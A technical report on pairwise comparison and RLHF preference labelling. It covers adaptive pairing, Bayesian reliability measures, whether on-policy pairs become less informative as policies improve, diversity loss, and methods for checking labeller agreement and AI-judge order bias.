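Part of the problem arises because the first pairs are random. A weak essay may happen to meet even weaker ones, win several times and get a high estimated score, and the software then wastes judgements by pairing it with good essays. De Vrindt and colleagues try to prevent this by representing each text as a list of numbers and first pairing the texts whose numbers are most similar. As judgements come in, the software gives less weight to similarity and more to Fisher information. In simulations, this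 produced accurate scores with fewer judgements and reduced the inflation of SSR.

The method relies on similar texts being similar in quality, which is plausible for a class of pupils answering the same question. The method would be a poor choice for training a reward model, because the most similar responses to a prompt are often near-duplicates, and comparing them gives very little information about what people want.

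In October 2026, Jayasinghe and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that items' scores cluster around an average and estimates their spread from the judgements. Each item gets a range of plausible scores, called a posterior distribution, instead of a single estimate. An item that has won its only three comparisons gets a moderately high score with a lot of uncertainty, so the model needs no separate correction to keep the score finite.

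The software can also predict the effect of a comparison before a judge makes it. For each pair, it calculates how the scores would change if either item won, and weights the two results by their probability. It can then choose the pair that should change the ranking most, reduce uncertainty about ranks most or separate the items best. Choosing the most uncertain pair no longer worked best at the highest noise level, where choosing the pair that should separate the items best gave the best ranking.

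Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a new measure, posterior separation reliability (PSR), to go with the model. If $\mu_i$ is the average of item $i$'s plausible scores and $\sigma_i^2$ is their variance,

$$\text{PSR} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \sigma_i^2}{\text{variance of } \mu_i}$$

PSR is 1 when no uncertainty is left and negative when the uncertainty exceeds the differences between items. Its formula resembles the one for SSR, but the two values mean different things because Bayesian averages lie closer together than the true scores, while ordinary estimates lie too far apart. The Bayesian averages are closer together because the model pulls uncertain items towards the middle. In the simplest case, with normal errors and a correct assumption about the spread, a reliability of $R$ corresponds to a PSR of $2 - 1/R$.

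| Reliability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR | −1.33 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

A researcher who required a PSR of 0.7, the customary threshold for SSR, would therefore be asking for a reliability of 0.77. In the simulations, PSR rose as the rankings became more accurate. But a computer generated every judgement, so we don't yet know how PSR behaves when human judges disagree about what makes an essay good.

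Jayasinghe and colleagues also replaced some of the simulated judgements with coin tosses. Replacing 30% of them had little effect on the ranking at moderate noise. This suggests that a few careless judges won't necessarily ruin a ranking, at least when the items differ clearly, as they did in these simulations. Random judgements matter more when two items are nearly tied. If 30% of judgements are coin tosses, the better item's margin above a 50% win rate shrinks by 30%, and finding out which of the two is better takes about twice as many judgements.

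They also prove that the model eventually finds the right order under adaptive pairing, provided every pair keeps coming up. A rule that always picks the most useful-looking pair may never return to some of the others, so the proof need not apply to it. Jayasinghe and colleagues solved this by adding some random pairing to such rules.

### Keeping a randomly paired slice

A team that collects preference data can adopt the same safeguard. It can choose most of its response pairs by any rule, as long as it also sets aside some pairs chosen at random and reports data quality from those alone. Software should draw the random pairs before anyone labels or scores the responses. The team shouldn't replace a random pair because it looks too close or too easy, since the sample would then no longer represent the responses as a whole. The same labellers should judge the random pairs and the rest, using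 the same form and without knowing which are which.

Preference datasets rarely have an SSR, but choosing pairs by how close the responses are also distorts the quality measures they usually use. Labellers agree less often on close pairs, so a team that switches to closer pairs will see agreement fall, even though neither the labellers nor the model's responses have changed. Switching to pairs with wider gaps would raise agreement, which would be just as misleading. A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels changes in the same way. When pairs are chosen at random, a change in agreement has to come from the responses or the labellers.

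The random sample can be fairly small. If two people label each of 1,000 random pairs and agree on 70% of them, the standard error of that figure is about 1.5 percentage points. In a project with 50,000 labels, these 2,000 labels are 4% of the total, and the team can still use them for training after calculating its quality figures.

Random pairs can also show whether a scale is too wide. The team fits its scores or reward model without these pairs, then predicts their winners. Suppose that in 50 of the pairs, the higher-scored response is predicted to win about 90% of the time but wins only 75%. The predicted gap is 2.2 logits and the real one is about 1.1, so the scale is about twice as wide as it should be. Fifty pairs are enough to notice this discrepancy, because the standard error of the 75% is about 6 points. With the eight identical essays, a handful of comparisons between A and H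 would have cast doubt on odds of 729 to 1.

RLHF may also create tournament-like pairs unintentionally. Training moves the policy towards responses that won, so the next round tends to pair responses that resemble earlier winners, much as a Swiss tournament pairs winners, and few comparisons connect the latest responses with the earliest. Nobody has shown that this stretches a reward model's scores as it stretches essay scores, and scoring every response with the same parameters may prevent it. A team can check by drawing some of the random pairs from all rounds so far, so that labellers sometimes compare a current response with one from an earlier policy.

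## Whether preference pairs lose information as a policy improves

This report uses "information collapse" to mean that each new batch of labels provides less information about which responses are better. The natural argument for expecting it in RLHF combines three processes that need not occur at the same time. The argument is that once all the samples are good, labellers can't tell them apart, so their labels become less informative.

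*Gaps in quality may shrink.* More pairs then become near-ties, which can still teach a reward model how people trade one quality against another.

*Responses may become near-duplicates.* Each label then usually carries little information, because the responses' features barely differ.

*Differences may become too subtle for the labeller to notice.* For example, a labeller may miss a dangerous mistake in advice about medicines, so the label is close to random even though one response is much better than the other.

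A policy could also converge on one phrasing for its answers and still get the key fact wrong half the time. Its responses would then be worded almost identically but differ widely in quality.

### What optimisation does to the gaps

According to the formula behind DPO, optimisation with a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. Suppose that the rewards of the starting policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Under the optimal policy, the density of a reward $r$ is proportional to

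$$e^{-(r-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\; e^{r/\tau} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\tau)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This is the same bell curve, moved up by $\sigma^2/\tau$. With $\sigma = 1$ logit and $\tau = 0.5$, the average response improves by 2 logits, so it beats an average response from the old policy 88% of the time. But two samples from the new policy differ in quality as much as two from the old one did, so a labeller should find the second round exactly as hard as the first.

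The result changes if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When a share $p$ of answers is correct, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, and optimisation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\tau}$.

| Pass rate | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reward | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.0099 |
| Pairs with one correct and one wrong answer | 9.5% | 50% | 9.5% | 2% |

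Raising the pass rate from 50% to 95% (which takes a $\tau$ of about 0.34) cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.0475. But as a policy's pass rate rises from 5% to 50%, it produces more pairs with a clear winner.

Both cases follow from the fact that, as $1/\tau$ increases, the variance of the reward changes at a rate equal to the reward's third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The variance falls when most responses are good and a few are bad, rises when most are mediocre and a few are excellent, and stays the same when the distribution is normal. We should therefore expect gaps to shrink mainly on prompts where the policy is already near a ceiling.

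*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) provides a little evidence about which case is realistic. It plots the rewards that two reward models gave to 400 completions for each of two randomly chosen prompts, and the distributions look roughly normal. But two prompts are very few, and the middle of a distribution is weak evidence about its upper tail. If training raises the mean reward by three standard deviations, only about one in 740 of the original policy's responses would exceed the new mean, and a sample of 400 would often include none of these.

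In the normal case, the gain in reward is also proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports approximately this relation during training. This is consistent with an unchanged spread but is only weak evidence for one, because Bai and colleagues argue that any policy still close to its starting point would show the same relation.

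How much the gaps between responses narrow also depends on the method of optimisation. Suppose a team draws 16 responses to each prompt and keeps only the one with the highest reward. If rewards are normally distributed, this raises the mean reward by about 1.8 standard deviations but shrinks the standard deviation to about 0.54 of its original value. Training with a KL penalty could in principle raise the mean by the same amount without narrowing the gaps at all.

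### Human labels from successive rounds

The oldest evidence on real labels comes from Anthropic's 2022 project. Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from an early model, 52,000 from a version that usually showed the best of 16 samples, and 22,000 from a series of RLHF policies. On held-out pairs from these three sets, their final preference model (another name for a reward model) predicted the crowdworkers' choices with 74%, 70% and 67% accuracy.

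A lack of data can't easily explain the first drop, since the second set was larger than the first. Keeping the best of 16 samples would narrow the gaps by itself, as the calculation above shows. If the preference model always recognised the better response, accuracies of 74% and 67% would correspond to spreads of about 1.1 and 0.7 logits. These figures are rough, because the preference model makes its own mistakes and the team had discarded the weakest preferences. Still, they suggest that the spread fell moderately and stayed well above the 0.3 logits at which essay methods struggle.

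Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and dropped further as they raised the threshold. They offer three reasons. Telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability, the training data contained few excellent responses, and two responses that both score highly will have similar scores. The similarity in scores results from selection rather than training. Keeping only the upper half of a normal distribution reduces its standard deviation by 40%, so accuracy would probably drop in this test even on responses from a policy that nobody had optimised.

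The later pairs were still useful despite the low accuracy. The team trained one policy with 44,000 comparisons from the early model and another with the same number drawn equally from all three sources. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The harder pairs were apparently more useful than the easier ones they replaced, perhaps because they covered the better responses that a trained policy produces. The greater variety of the mixture may also have helped.

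For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators write a prompt, choose between two responses and rate the winner as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". Over 14 weekly batches totalling 1.4 million comparisons, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. The developers attributed this to annotators increasingly having to choose between two equally good responses.

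This is the most direct evidence for the premise, because people gave the ratings and the policy improved between batches. But it is hard to interpret because other things changed too. The developers told annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and they recruited more annotators as the project grew. The average response lengthened from 159 to 259 tokens (words or parts of words). Long answers to hard questions are difficult to compare even when one is much better, so some of the "unsure" ratings may reflect the limits of the judges rather than smaller gaps in quality. The two responses in each pair also came from different variants of the model, sampled with different degrees of randomness, so two samples from a single policy would probably have been even more alike.

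The reward model found the weakly rated pairs hard to predict, too.

| Annotator's rating of the winner | Accuracy of the helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

However, the reward model's accuracy kept improving with each week's data until the end. Later batches may have contained less information per label, but they still added some.

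*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer series of rounds, which ended in 2025 and produced 15 generations of a Meta model for social chat, with annotators' preferences as the main reward signal. Meta released eight generations to the public, and seven of these increased users' engagement in week-long trials, so the process kept producing better models, at least by Meta's measure. But the developers also used fresh conversations and examples of good answers, and the pairs included rewritten responses and responses from a pool of different models, so the result doesn't show how informative two samples from the newest model would have been. In every generation, annotators also checked for "templated" responses, which repeat a stock pattern or phrase, because this was one of the two most common failures.

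We can test whether a weak preference means anything by asking the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had originally found it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had found it only slightly better. Chance could explain the difference, and the second figure is compatible with random choice. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to test their models.

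According to the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), labels range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and the field lacks tools for determining where a particular label falls in that range.

People have therefore labelled pairs late in training, and the evidence suggests that those pairs are harder to judge. But these results don't show whether the difficulty comes from smaller gaps in quality, near-duplicate responses or the limits of the judges. Separating these causes would require the same group of people to label each pair several times in every round, using the same kind of prompts and two responses from the current policy, with experts checking some of the pairs.

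### How much variety training removes

The evidence that responses become more alike is stronger, though much of it comes from tasks with checkable answers rather than from RLHF. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models from the same base model through training on example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. The "Think" line learns to reason at length before answering, while the "Instruct" line answers directly. The study measures variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct answers in a set of samples. The score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 at the end of training. On one set of school mathematics problems it was only 1.3, which means that 16 samples had little more variety than a single sample.

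Much of this loss of variety happened before any training on preference pairs. In the Think line, training on example answers removed 62% of the base model's variety, possibly because the examples came from only two teacher models. The Instruct line lost only 38% at the same stage, perhaps because its examples were more varied, and reinforcement learning then reduced its variety further. A team that starts RLHF from a model like Think may therefore get near-duplicate responses in its first batch.

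A measure of the difference in meaning between samples also fell, from 0.32 to 0.12 in the Think line and to 0.11 in the Instruct line. If a reward model's features narrowed to the same extent, each label in the Think line would carry about a seventh as much information as before if the measure tracks distance, or three eighths if it tracks squared distance. The drop doesn't show that the gaps in quality shrank too, because two answers to a mathematics problem can have nearly the same meaning even when one contains a wrong number.

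*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of responses fell continuously during RLHF. Entropy is low when a policy puts most of its probability on a few responses. The decline depended on how the reward was calculated. On tasks where the judge had no reference answer, the paper's proposed method kept entropy higher than the standard method did.

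Narrowing can even spread to questions that the policy can't answer. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers to questions on which every attempt so far had been wrong. The paper's explanation is that a policy learns to concentrate on one answer where it succeeds, and this carries over to questions where it hasn't. Two samples may then be alike because both make the same mistake. A labeller is right to split evenly on such a pair, but the even split isn't evidence that the policy has become good.

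A KL penalty offers limited protection against loss of variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified problem with a fixed list of possible answers. In this problem, variety collapses without the penalty, and even with it the trained policy can be no more varied than the starting one. The formula for the optimal policy suggests why, since two answers with the same reward keep their original proportions. The penalty can therefore preserve variety among good answers but can't restore what an earlier stage of training removed.

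Only one of these studies tracks both similarity and quality from round to round. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B, a fairly small model, to judge its own responses. In each of four rounds, the model wrote several responses per prompt, scored them, and was then trained with DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. GPT-4o-mini also scored these chosen and rejected responses so that the rounds would be comparable. The difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores shrank by a factor of nine, while their internal representations became steadily more similar.

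This looks like smaller gaps and near-duplication together, but the model picked the best and worst responses itself and may have become worse at it. GPT-4o-mini would then give the model's picks closer scores even if the full set of responses was as varied as before. Pairs picked by a stronger outside judge produced better models, so poor selection was probably part of the problem. The five-point scale also leaves little room for differences once most responses score near the top.

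Wang and colleagues show mathematically why similar pairs make DPO less effective. A DPO update is the difference between two gradients, one for each response, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. Each gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that response more likely. When the two responses have nearly the same internal representation, the gradients nearly cancel, so the update is small. This small gradient difference is DPO's equivalent of a small feature difference, and more labels can make up for it only slowly.

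The model still improved during the four rounds, even though the score gap fell ninefold. Its win rate against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an automatic judge, was 11.0% after the first round and rose to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the next three. The narrower gap did slow progress, since the win rate reached 29.1% when the rejected responses could come from the initial model instead.

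### Small reward differences slow the policy down

Shrinking gaps can cause trouble even when the labels and the reward model are perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the step in which reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase its reward. Their central quantity is the variance of the reward over a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two independent samples,

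$$\text{Var}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

so it is directly tied to the gaps in on-policy pairs, as the reward model scores them. When the variance is low, every response earns about the same reward, and the policy gets hardly any indication of which way to change. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. An eightfold fall in variance therefore doubles this minimum. In the pass-or-fail example, going from a pass rate of 50% to 95% raises it by a factor of 1.7, though the real slowdown could be much greater.

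For their main experiment they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several different reward models. Collecting human labels would have been expensive, so a high-quality reward model served as the "true" reward and supplied the preferences. One of the other reward models ranked every pair correctly but gave all the responses similar scores. (Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so the researchers first put all the reward models on the same scale.)

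| Reward model | Variance of the reward | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few reward models. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because a policy eventually exploits an inaccurate reward model's mistakes.

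This experiment shows how small gaps affect the policy's training. Razin and colleagues measured the variance for the initial policy only, so the experiment does not show that training makes the gaps small. The table also contains some evidence in favour of on-policy pairs. A reward model trained on them gave the policy's own responses scores with twice the variance of those from a reward model trained on other models' responses, and it ranked the policy's responses more accurately.

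### The case that on-policy pairs become more informative

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, argue that later batches of labels can be worth more than earlier ones. They analyse a simple form of DPO in which each round samples new pairs from the current policy and has them labelled. A policy is a good source of data, in their analysis, if its responses vary in the same ways as those of the target policy, the one that would be optimal under people's true preferences. The coverage number $C$ measures how far it falls short. It is the smallest number for which

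$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the response features under the current policy, $V(\pi^*)$ is the same matrix for the target, and the inequality has to hold in every direction. A large $C$ means that the target policy's responses differ in some respect in which the current policy's responses hardly differ at all. Two samples from the current policy would then say little about that respect, so we would need many labels.

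The first batch moves the policy closer to the target, which improves the guaranteed coverage, so the next batch moves it closer still. If each batch is big enough, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a limit set by the batch size. Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error and $R$ a bound on the distance between the starting policy and the target. Ignoring constants and minor terms, a learner restricted to the starting policy's responses needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the on-policy learner needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. For $C = 100$, $R = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the restricted learner needs about 10,000 labels and the on-policy learner about 900. Kim and colleagues also report steady gains over successive rounds in experiments with language models.

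The pass-or-fail example shows how both this and the premise of information collapse can be true. If the policy's pass rate starts at 5% and the target is 50%, on-policy pairs become more than five times as informative about the value of a correct answer. If it starts at 50% and the target is 95%, they lose four fifths of their information. The theorem covers the second case too, because it guarantees performance for the worst policy within a given distance of the target, and that worst case improves as the distance shrinks. It doesn't guarantee that each batch is more informative than the last. To show how badly a fixed dataset can do, Kim and colleagues use a starting policy that concentrates on a few answers and a target that is almost evenly spread. Training adds variety in that example, whereas the studies of real language models mostly found that it removes variety.

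The proof also assumes that the target policy's responses vary by at least some amount $\lambda$ in every direction, and the required batch size grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With a single pass-or-fail feature, $1/\lambda$ is 4 for a target pass rate of 50%, 21 for 95% and about 1,000 for 99.9%. The assumption therefore largely rules out near-duplicates at the end of training. (Kim and colleagues can do without it if half of the pairs come from a specially designed fixed sampler.)

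The penalty also has to be measured against the original policy. Some methods penalise drift from the previous round's policy instead, so the effect of the reward compounds. With $\tau = 1$, a pass rate of 50% would rise to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over four rounds, and the policy would eventually give only the highest-scoring answer. If rewards were normally distributed, their spread would stay the same however many rounds were run, but real responses can't keep improving without limit.

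Finally, Kim and colleagues assume that the feedback is "exact", meaning that labellers choose the better response with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. A labeller who is close to guessing on a near-tie therefore still gives exact feedback. The theory applies to near-ties, although halving the final error still takes about four times as many labels.

The assumption does exclude a labeller who misses differences that matter or has a consistent bias. Kim and colleagues note that the policy will then converge to the labeller's preferences instead of the true ones. If labellers overlook a dangerous mistake about medicines and like the reassuring tone of the reply that contains it, each round will make such replies more common, and the labels may even become more consistent.

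## Checking a labelling run for lost information

A labelling run that has lost information looks much like any other, because every pair still has a winner. To find out how much information those choices carry, a team has to label some pairs more than once and work out why the labels disagree. In a large project, this takes only a few percent of the budget.

### Label some pairs twice

The team draws a random sample of pairs (the randomly paired slice suggested earlier will do) and has a second person label each one without seeing the first label. If the better response wins a judgement with probability $p$, both people choose it with probability $p^2$ and both choose the other with probability $(1-p)^2$. So

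$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2(p-\tfrac12)^2$$

We can solve this for $p$ and convert $p$ into a gap. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for that level of agreement to be two standard errors above chance.

| Agreement | Probability that the better response wins | Typical gap in logits | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.82 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.96 | 100 |
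| 55% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 400 |
| 52% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2,500 |
| 51% | 0.57 | 0.28 | 10,000 |

With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a rate of 55% is barely distinguishable from chance. Even 400 is optimistic, because if the true rate is 55%, half of all samples will fall below it. Using 800 pairs gives about an 80% chance of a clear result. For a small gap of $\Delta$ logits, the rate exceeds 50% by roughly $\Delta^2/8$, so halving the gap multiplies the number of pairs needed by 16. A gap of 0.1 logits would take about 640,000 pairs, before any doubling to improve the chance of a clear result.

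Collecting more labels per pair reduces the total number of labels needed for a given number of comparisons between labels. Five people who label the same pair provide ten comparisons, so 250 pairs with five labels each provide 2,500 comparisons from 1,250 labels. Getting the same number of comparisons with two labels per pair would take 2,500 pairs and 5,000 labels.

The typical gap is an average, so it can hide a few important pairs. Agreement of 52% could mean that every pair has a gap of 0.4 logits, or that 4% of pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are exact ties. Collecting ten labels on each of 200 pairs would usually distinguish these cases. About eight pairs would have unanimous labels if 4% had obvious winners, compared with about one if every gap were 0.4 logits.

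Labels can be useful for training even when they agree barely more often than chance. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small model with DPO on simulated labels, some of them deliberately wrong. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time. If every label has a 45% chance of being wrong, two labels agree only 50.5% of the time, and a team would need about 40,000 pairs to notice that the labels were better than chance. However, once the error rate passed 40%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points.

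### Agreement and noise in published data

Recent studies report different levels of agreement, partly because they differ in which answers judges may give. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had researchers compare 400 pairs of chatbot answers, with ties allowed. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares human and AI judgements of research ideas, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares human and AI judgements of chatbot conversations. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges against human labels on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers.

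| Who was compared | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One person, three days apart | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% |
| Two people, ties allowed | Awuni and colleagues | 66.5% |
| Two people, ties allowed | *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 44% |
| A person and an AI judge, ties allowed | *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 64–65% |
| Two AI judges, ties allowed | *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 82% |
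| A person and an AI judge | *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* | about 70% |
| Two AI judges | *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* | about 80% |
| A person and an AI judge, human ties left out | Norman and colleagues | 79–85% |

With three possible answers, chance agreement can be as low as a third, so the 44% may be better than chance even though it is below half. The two people rarely preferred opposite ideas, since in 90% of cases they either agreed or at least one of them called a tie.

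Cohen's $\kappa$ adjusts for chance by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. On this scale, the judges that Norman and colleagues tested scored only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the whole drop from percentage agreement to chance, but chance can't account for all of it. If three answers are equally common, 85% agreement gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.78. The percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties, and $\kappa$ apparently includes them, so ties probably explain much of the difference.

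AI judges agree with each other more than they agree with people. This may be because they share a sound judgement or a habit, such as favouring tidy formatting, and agreement alone can't show which.

Papers on reward models often call 20% to 40% of preference labels "noisy". The figure comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler, who tabulated how often one set of judges disagreed with another. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, repeat it as the share of pairs that may be "corrupted". But under the Bradley–Terry model, two careful labellers disagree 20% of the time when the gap between two responses is 2.1 logits, and 40% of the time when it is just under 1. Ordinary gaps would produce the whole range even if nobody were careless. For a team's own data, Zhang and colleagues suggest the better method of having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5%, but this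 still counts near-ties as errors unless each pair gets several new labels.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, software that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability.

| Dataset | Labels flagged as noisy |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% |
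| UltraFeedback | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | 39.0% |
| SHP | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues' method looks at one response at a time, so their results don't show that Anthropic's labels are ten times worse than HelpSteer's. HelpSteer has a rating for each response, which suits this method, but Anthropic's data records only which response in each pair won. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, about twice the number of pairs, so they seem to have split the pairs and labelled each response good or bad according to whether it won.

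A good response that lost to an excellent one then counts as bad. Suppose judges never make a mistake and a classifier scores the quality of each response perfectly. If it classifies the better half of responses as good, it will still contradict a quarter of the labels, because a quarter of winners come from the worse half and a quarter of losers from the better half. Much of the difference between the datasets may therefore come from the method.

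### Find out why labellers disagree

Agreement near 50% has several possible causes. To tell them apart, the team needs repeat labels from the same person as well as from different people, and some pairs whose difference in quality it already knows.

| Cause | Two different labellers | The same labeller again | Pairs with a known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | About 50% agreement | About 50% agreement | Labellers usually choose the better response |
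| Tastes are divided | About 50% | Well above 50% | Labellers usually choose the better response |
| Labellers are careless | About 50% | About 50% | Labellers choose almost at random |
| Labellers miss subtle differences | About 50% | About 50% | Labellers choose well when the difference is plain, but not when it is hidden |

If each labeller $j$ has their own probability $p_j$ of choosing a given response, labellers' rate of agreement with themselves exceeds their rate of agreement with each other by $2\,\text{Var}(p_j)$. For example, if half the labellers choose the warmer reply 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, labellers agree with themselves 82% of the time and with a random colleague 50% of the time.

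People may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The three-day wait in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reduces this risk. People in that study agreed with their first answer 68% of the time, which is low given that a language model had picked the 15 pairs with the most substantial differences from each person's 100. Agreement would probably have been lower on pairs drawn at random. But the 68% comes from 75 repeats, so its standard error is more than 5 percentage points.

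Pairs with a known difference in quality show whether labellers are paying attention. A team can reuse pairs that many trusted labellers have already judged, or deliberately damage one response. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, cut some answers short, and all five AI judges tested preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. Such obvious differences catch careless labellers, but a labeller who notices them can still miss a wrong dose in a paragraph about medicines. Some of the test pairs should therefore contain mistakes that are hard to spot, ideally in the more fluent response.

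These pairs can also be used to estimate how much carelessness lowers agreement. If labellers choose the better response only 75% of the time at a gap of 2 logits, instead of the expected 88%, about a third of their choices may be random, because the margin over 50% is 25 points instead of 38, or 0.66 of the expected size. On other pairs, the amount by which agreement exceeds 50% should then shrink to $0.66^2$, or 0.43, of its size. Agreement would drop from 64% to 56% without any change in the responses.

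One careless annotator can cause much of the information loss in a labelling run. Awuni and colleagues began with three annotators and dropped one whose $\kappa$ with each of the others was 0.14 to 0.18, while the other two reached 0.48 with each other. Unusual tastes could produce the same pattern, but this annotator had also reported nearly the same high confidence throughout and left no notes, while each of the others had left at least 229. The team had set these criteria in advance, which made it harder to drop someone merely for disagreeing.

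### Swap the order and include identical pairs

Judges who share a bias can agree often even when the responses are equally good. Awuni and colleagues tested four older open-weight models as judges and found that they chose the first response shown 77.8% of the time. If two such judges saw two equal responses in the same order, they would agree about 65% of the time, and the repeat-label formula would give a quality gap of 1.25 logits when the true gap is zero. If the second judge saw the responses in the reverse order, they would agree about 35% of the time.

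Each pair should appear in both orders, with the order chosen at random for each labeller. The share of first-shown responses that win across the whole batch then measures the average order bias. This share should also be calculated for each labeller, because one person's bias towards the first response can cancel another's bias towards the second in the average.

When Awuni and colleagues showed their AI judges each pair in both orders, the judges changed their choice on 55.4% of pairs. If a judge only found the responses hard to separate, it would change its choice with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its chance of choosing a given response. That probability can't exceed 50%, so the excess must come from the order. Gemma changed its choice on 78.8% of pairs, while Llama and Qwen stayed below 50%, so their changes could come from close pairs, order bias or both. Counting every reversed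 pair as a tie removes position bias, but it also discards any real preference the judge had.

Other recent figures for AI judges range widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, across 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3%, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. For the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in this way, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder benchmark. Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more consistent on the harder benchmark.

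A model can show little order bias on one task and much more on another. Norman and colleagues found almost none in Claude Opus 4.6. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, the same model had an order coefficient of −0.622, compared with 0.070 for people. If these are logits, the model would choose the version presented as A only about 35% of the time when the two were equally good.

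People seem less affected by response order than LLM judges. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Showing the same person a pair again in reverse order is harder, and *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation quality, avoided it because annotators might remember the pair. A long delay can help. The human raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw some pairs again in reverse and gave exactly the same rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, though preferences may be less stable than similarity ratings.

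Having an AI judge repeat a comparison is easy but often uninformative. Norman and colleagues set the judges' temperature to 0, so each model nearly always gave its most probable answer. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself but favoured one position 69% of the time. The repeat-label formula doesn't apply to these repeats because they aren't independent draws.

Pairs of identical responses provide another check. If labellers have to choose, they should pick the first and the second about equally often, and if they can declare a tie, nearly all should. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* gave identical responses the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements, so most were evidently reading the responses.

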